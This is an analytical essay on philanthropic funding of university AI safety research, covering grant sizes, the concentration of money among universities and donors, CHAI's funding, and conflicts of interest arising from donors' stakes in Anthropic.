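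The eight benchmark grants since 2022 have a median of about $950,000. The median for the other 13 project grants is $343,000, almost the same as in 2021. Professors working on other topics have therefore not been getting noticeably larger grants, although the funder's budget has grown several times over.

### Why the length of a grant matters

Open Philanthropy recommended $520,000 over four years for a University of Toronto project on understanding and controlling machine learning systems, and $562,128 over two years for David Bau's work at Northeastern. That is $130,000 a year for Toronto and about $281,000 a year for Bau, so Bau could hire about twice as many people at once.

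The total size of a renewal can also be misleading, because grants differ in length. Liang's second grant was only 12% larger than his first, but it was a year shorter and so gave him 50% more per year. CHAI's two main grants can be compared directly because both lasted five years. The first provided about $1.1 million a year and the renewal $2.4 million.

Annual amounts also show which grants can support a permanent group. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* describes the $885,000 for Texas as a two-year gift for research and field-building under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. That is $442,500 a year, more than any of the first project grants to professors. But a doctorate takes much longer than two years, so Tarsney and Knox would need other money before they could promise a new student funding for the whole degree.

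### What $300,000 buys

Liang's 2017 budget was about $111,000 a year per student. At that rate, $300,000 supports one student for 2.7 years, or 2.5 years if the university adds 10% overhead, the limit in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

Postdoctoral researchers earn more than graduate students but don't pay tuition. FLI's postdoctoral fellowship provides $90,000 a year, including research costs. At that rate, $300,000 would fund one researcher for 3.3 years, or for three years if 10% went to overhead. It would cover less time at a university that also charges grants for pensions and health insurance.

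The same money pays for more student research as a fellowship than as a project grant. Open Philanthropy expected to spend $291,000 on the average fellow in its 2019 class, for up to five years of study. The professor has to find other funding for computers, staff and their own time, which a project grant often covers.

A three-year grant of $300,000 suits a single postdoctoral researcher but is an awkward size for supporting a student. It can pay for most of one student's research but doesn't last until a new student finishes a degree, so the professor needs a renewal, a teaching post for the student or another donor.

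### Concentration among universities

The percentages below cover FLI's two competitions and the Open Philanthropy and SFF grants with a known amount and university, including payments to BERI for a named group. They include an assumed $650,000 for each of the 23 academics in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Mila counts as a university group, fellowships are excluded, and each grant is dated by when it was awarded.

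| | 2015–2020 | 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $25.3 million | $95.1 million |
| Share of the largest recipient, Berkeley | 46% | 25% |
| Share of the top five | 82% | 68% |
| Share of the top ten | 89% | 80% |

These totals exclude the Georgetown centre and FHI's large 2018 package, only part of which was for AI. With both included, Georgetown is the largest recipient, and its share fell from 59% to 33%. The top five recipients' share fell from 94% to 74%, and the top ten's from 97% to 85%.

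The money has clearly spread out, whichever version is used. The 2021 call alone accounts for much of this change. Berkeley's own grants doubled from $11.5 million to $23.3 million, and its share fell only because the total grew faster.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is second in the later period, with about $20 million. Most of that comes from two Open Philanthropy grants for research on AI trends and their effects, $13,277,348 in March 2022 and $3,600,000 in 2025. The 2022 grant is larger than CHAI's renewal. Including it raises universities' share of Open Philanthropy's AI money up to about 2023, without Georgetown, from 21% to about 27%. If research on trends doesn't count as safety work, both grants should be excluded, which would make Berkeley's share since 2021 30% and the top five's share 62%.

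These percentages could change substantially if Coefficient Giving published the awards from its 2025 call. Those awards may well be spread more widely than the grants with known amounts, or they could have gone mostly to the same five recipients.

### CHAI's money from all donors

CHAI is the clearest case of concentration, because one donor's money has dominated it from the start:

| Donor | Route | Amount |
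|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Direct to Berkeley | $17,710,796 |
| Open Philanthropy | Through BERI | $2,581,160 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Direct, for the centre | $779,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Direct, for Andrew Critch's work there | $898,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Through BERI | $1,047,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | Through BERI | $250,000 |
| Total | | $23,265,956 |

Open Philanthropy's money for CHAI through BERI includes four grants. The earliest, $250,000 in January 2019, paid for machine learning engineers. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, professors and students had persuaded the funder that CHAI would make more progress with such engineers. A $705,000 grant followed later that year. Open Philanthropy then recommended $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it, and $500,000 over two years for further research.

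The total is a minimum because it omits the July 2017 grant to BERI, private gifts and money that Russell raised before the centre opened. His FLI award and the Leverhulme grant would add $1.84 million, but both were for his own research and students, and the centre may never have controlled the money.

Adding up these figures could count some money twice, because BERI reports spending that came from grants already in the table. Some grants also have two payees. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* lists $244,728 for a summer programme, but its description mentions "a pair of grants totaling $380,800". BERI received the other $136,072, so adding the full $380,800 to a list of BERI's grants would count BERI's share twice.

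CHAI received $23.3 million, about a fifth of all the money in the concentration figures and two-thirds of Berkeley's share. Open Philanthropy provided 87% of CHAI's total. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. To meet that standard during its five-year renewal, CHAI would have needed more than $2.39 million a year from funders other than Open Philanthropy. Tallinn and McCaleb together gave an average of about $730,000 a year between 2021 and 2023.

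### Who rarely appears

Universities outside the United States, Britain and Canada received no more than about 3% of the money. Most of that went to Tübingen, the Australian National University and the Technion, with smaller amounts for Padova, Munich, Federation University and a few others. None of the named recipients is in Africa, Latin America, India, China or Japan.

The donors fund some groups in those regions, but not at universities. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $474,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub, plus up to $496,000 in matching money. It listed nothing for any university in Asia outside Israel. This could be because American charity law makes foreign grants more work, which may discourage a small staff, but a lack of applicants is just as plausible an explanation.

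Universities that mainly teach are also rare among the recipients. Open Philanthropy recommended $39,000 to San José State University for Yan Zhang's research on AI forecasting and governance, and Smith College won $78,289 in FLI's 2018 competition. Professors at these universities have heavier teaching loads and few or no doctoral students. These constraints matter less for forecasting or philosophy than for experiments on large models, so donors who looked could probably find more good small projects at these universities.

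### Concentration among donors

Funding has spread among universities but become more concentrated among donors. Open Philanthropy provided 64% of the traceable money up to 2020, not counting about $1.3 million it gave through FLI. FLI's competitions provided 31%. Since 2021, Open Philanthropy has provided 82% and Tallinn about 16%.

Most of the funding still comes from Open Philanthropy, even with newer donors included. Its share since 2021 would be 74% even if every dollar of Schmidt Sciences' $10 million programme in 2025 had gone to universities. Counting the unpublished awards from Open Philanthropy's own 2025 call would raise that share.

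Coefficient Giving agrees that there are too few donors. It says that it and Good Ventures make up "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. For example, it admits it was slow to notice that more capable AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advises donors separately, had been supporting such work in the meantime.

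### The objection from dependence

Critics of this arrangement make an argument with roughly four steps:

1. A few donors provide most of the money for AI safety research at universities.
2. Those donors have similar beliefs and interests.
3. Researchers therefore neglect questions that the donors don't care about.
4. Researchers also become less willing to reach conclusions that would hurt the donors.

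The percentages above confirm the claim about money, at least for philanthropic grants. The claim would be much weaker if it covered all research relevant to safety, since professors do a lot of that with government or company funding. A robustness researcher can usually apply elsewhere, but someone who studies how a very capable system might deceive its developers has had fewer funders to apply to.

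### Do the donors think alike?

Moskovitz, Tuna, Tallinn and FLI all take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, which most donors to universities have never considered. They also rely on overlapping circles of advisers. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* traces money through different intermediaries to the same organisations, and points out that even the National Science Foundation's safety programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy. A professor who counts three sources of funding may therefore have fewer than three independent ones.

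The same essay presents METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, as having taken a different path. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts. But SFF lists $775,000 from Tallinn for METR in 2026, and up to $1,426,000 more in matching money. Organisations in this field that leave one of these two large donors often rely more on the other.

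The donors disagree about what to do, though. Tallinn wants restrictions on AI, while Open Philanthropy has put far more into benchmarks and technical research. FLI is also much warier than Open Philanthropy of fellows who work at the leading AI companies. Even in SFF's 2026 round, Moskovitz and Tallinn gave very different amounts to many of the same groups. These differences give a professor some choice, but not much if one donor has five times as much money for universities as the other.

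### Has the research become narrower?

Donors influence which topics researchers study. Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals named the subjects it would fund, and over half of its technical safety money in 2024 went to benchmarks. It is harder to say whether the field as a whole became narrower, because some of the funded professors would otherwise have studied subjects unrelated to safety. Giving them a grant for one safety topic adds to the range of safety research.

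According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Oliver Habryka argues that worries about Moskovitz's reputation have increasingly limited Open Philanthropy's grants since mid-2023, and that poor communication between its staff and Good Ventures made this worse. Open Philanthropy disputed his account in a written response. Habryka is well informed but has a stake in the matter, since he runs a non-profit that has sought money from these donors and has helped run funds of his own. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Good Ventures passes up some excellent opportunities, but its example is conservative policy groups, which is weak evidence about university laboratories.

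Staff shortages are another possible explanation. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its work for a year or two. He added that when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to start.

If he is right, the donor's hiring mattered more than its beliefs, but dependence on one donor is still a problem. When a funder with four-fifths of the money can't find enough qualified staff, good applicants everywhere have to wait. A second large funder with its own staff would fix that, even if it agreed with the first about everything.

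### The donors' shares in AI companies

The most serious worry about independence is that several donors own part of Anthropic, whose products safety researchers study. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. FTX put in $500 million before it collapsed. According to Fortune (2025), the sale of that stake raised $884 million to help repay FTX's customers.

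Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz put $20 million to $50 million into Anthropic's first two rounds and that his stake is worth $3 billion to $9 billion, based on the company's January 2026 valuation. These are rough estimates from a secondary source, but even $3 billion is about 25 times all the university money in the concentration figures, excluding Georgetown. The wiki also reports that he moved $500 million of the stake into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. He can't spend that part on himself, but the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

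Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and has since joined Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The argument holds even if everyone is honest. If a drug company paid most of the scientists who test its drugs, we would discount a favourable result because we couldn't tell how the scientists would have behaved if the drug had failed. We would also wonder which studies nobody had proposed. A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a weaker version of this conflict of interest, since the company isn't paying and the donor may care more about safety than about the shares.

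This could matter for Liang's work at Stanford. With Open Philanthropy's support, he created Cybench, a set of computer security tests that evaluators now regularly run on advanced models before release. A poor safety result could delay a product and lower the value of Moskovitz's shares. Nothing suggests that his shareholding affected Cybench, and because the tests are public, other researchers can check them for bias. It would be much harder to tell whether a shareholder had influenced a professor's decision not to write a paper calling for Anthropic to stop training new models.

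### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the grants can point to the freedom they give recipients. SFF describes nearly all its university grants as general support, and Open Philanthropy let its early recipients change their plans. Tenured professors also keep their salaries if a donor leaves. This defense works well for Russell or Liang, but it is weaker for their students and for BERI staff, whose jobs may depend on the next grant. It was weakest at FHI, where the university could end most contracts by letting them run out.

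General support doesn't do much to ease worries about renewal, either, because a professor who can spend this year's grant on anything may still avoid annoying the only donor likely to provide next year's.

Open Philanthropy has also published reasons for its grants, which lets critics check them. Its explanation of the grant that launched CHAI discussed Russell's other funding and included a forecast that could have proved embarrassing. The renewal grant was more than twice as large, but its explanation is one sentence about expanding research and training. Many recent grants have no explanation. Berkeley staff reviewed both CHAI entries before publication. Such review probably prevents mistakes, though it also makes an entry less likely to criticize the recipient frankly.

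The best defence of relying on so few donors is that there were hardly any others, as when CHAI launched. Had Russell refused the 2016 grant, he would have been more independent but would have had a much smaller group or none. Funding is still scarce. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce the risks of climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024.

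This reply explains how the dependence arose and gives a professor a good reason to accept the money, but it doesn't show that the dependence is harmless. Coefficient Giving seems to agree, since it advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety and has occasionally offered to match outside gifts to encourage grantees to look for more funders. It thinks having several funders matters most for policy groups, whose credibility depends on who pays them. A university lab that tests AI companies' models has much the same need for credibility.

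There is good evidence that a few donors dominate the funding and that some of them have large financial interests in one AI company, Anthropic. There is also some evidence that donors' priorities steer research. There is no evidence that a donor has suppressed or altered a university group's findings, but this is only mildly reassuring because such interference would rarely leave a public record. Comparing what professors with and without these grants have published about Anthropic would be a fairer test, but there are too few of them to compare.

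New donors may soon reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tallinn, but not its dependence on Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company's staff plan to donate much of their wealth, a good deal of it probably to AI safety. Hundreds of donors would be far less likely than two to withdraw all at once over a disagreement or a scandal. But they would all have earned their money from the same company, so a fall in its share price would shrink all their budgets at the same time.
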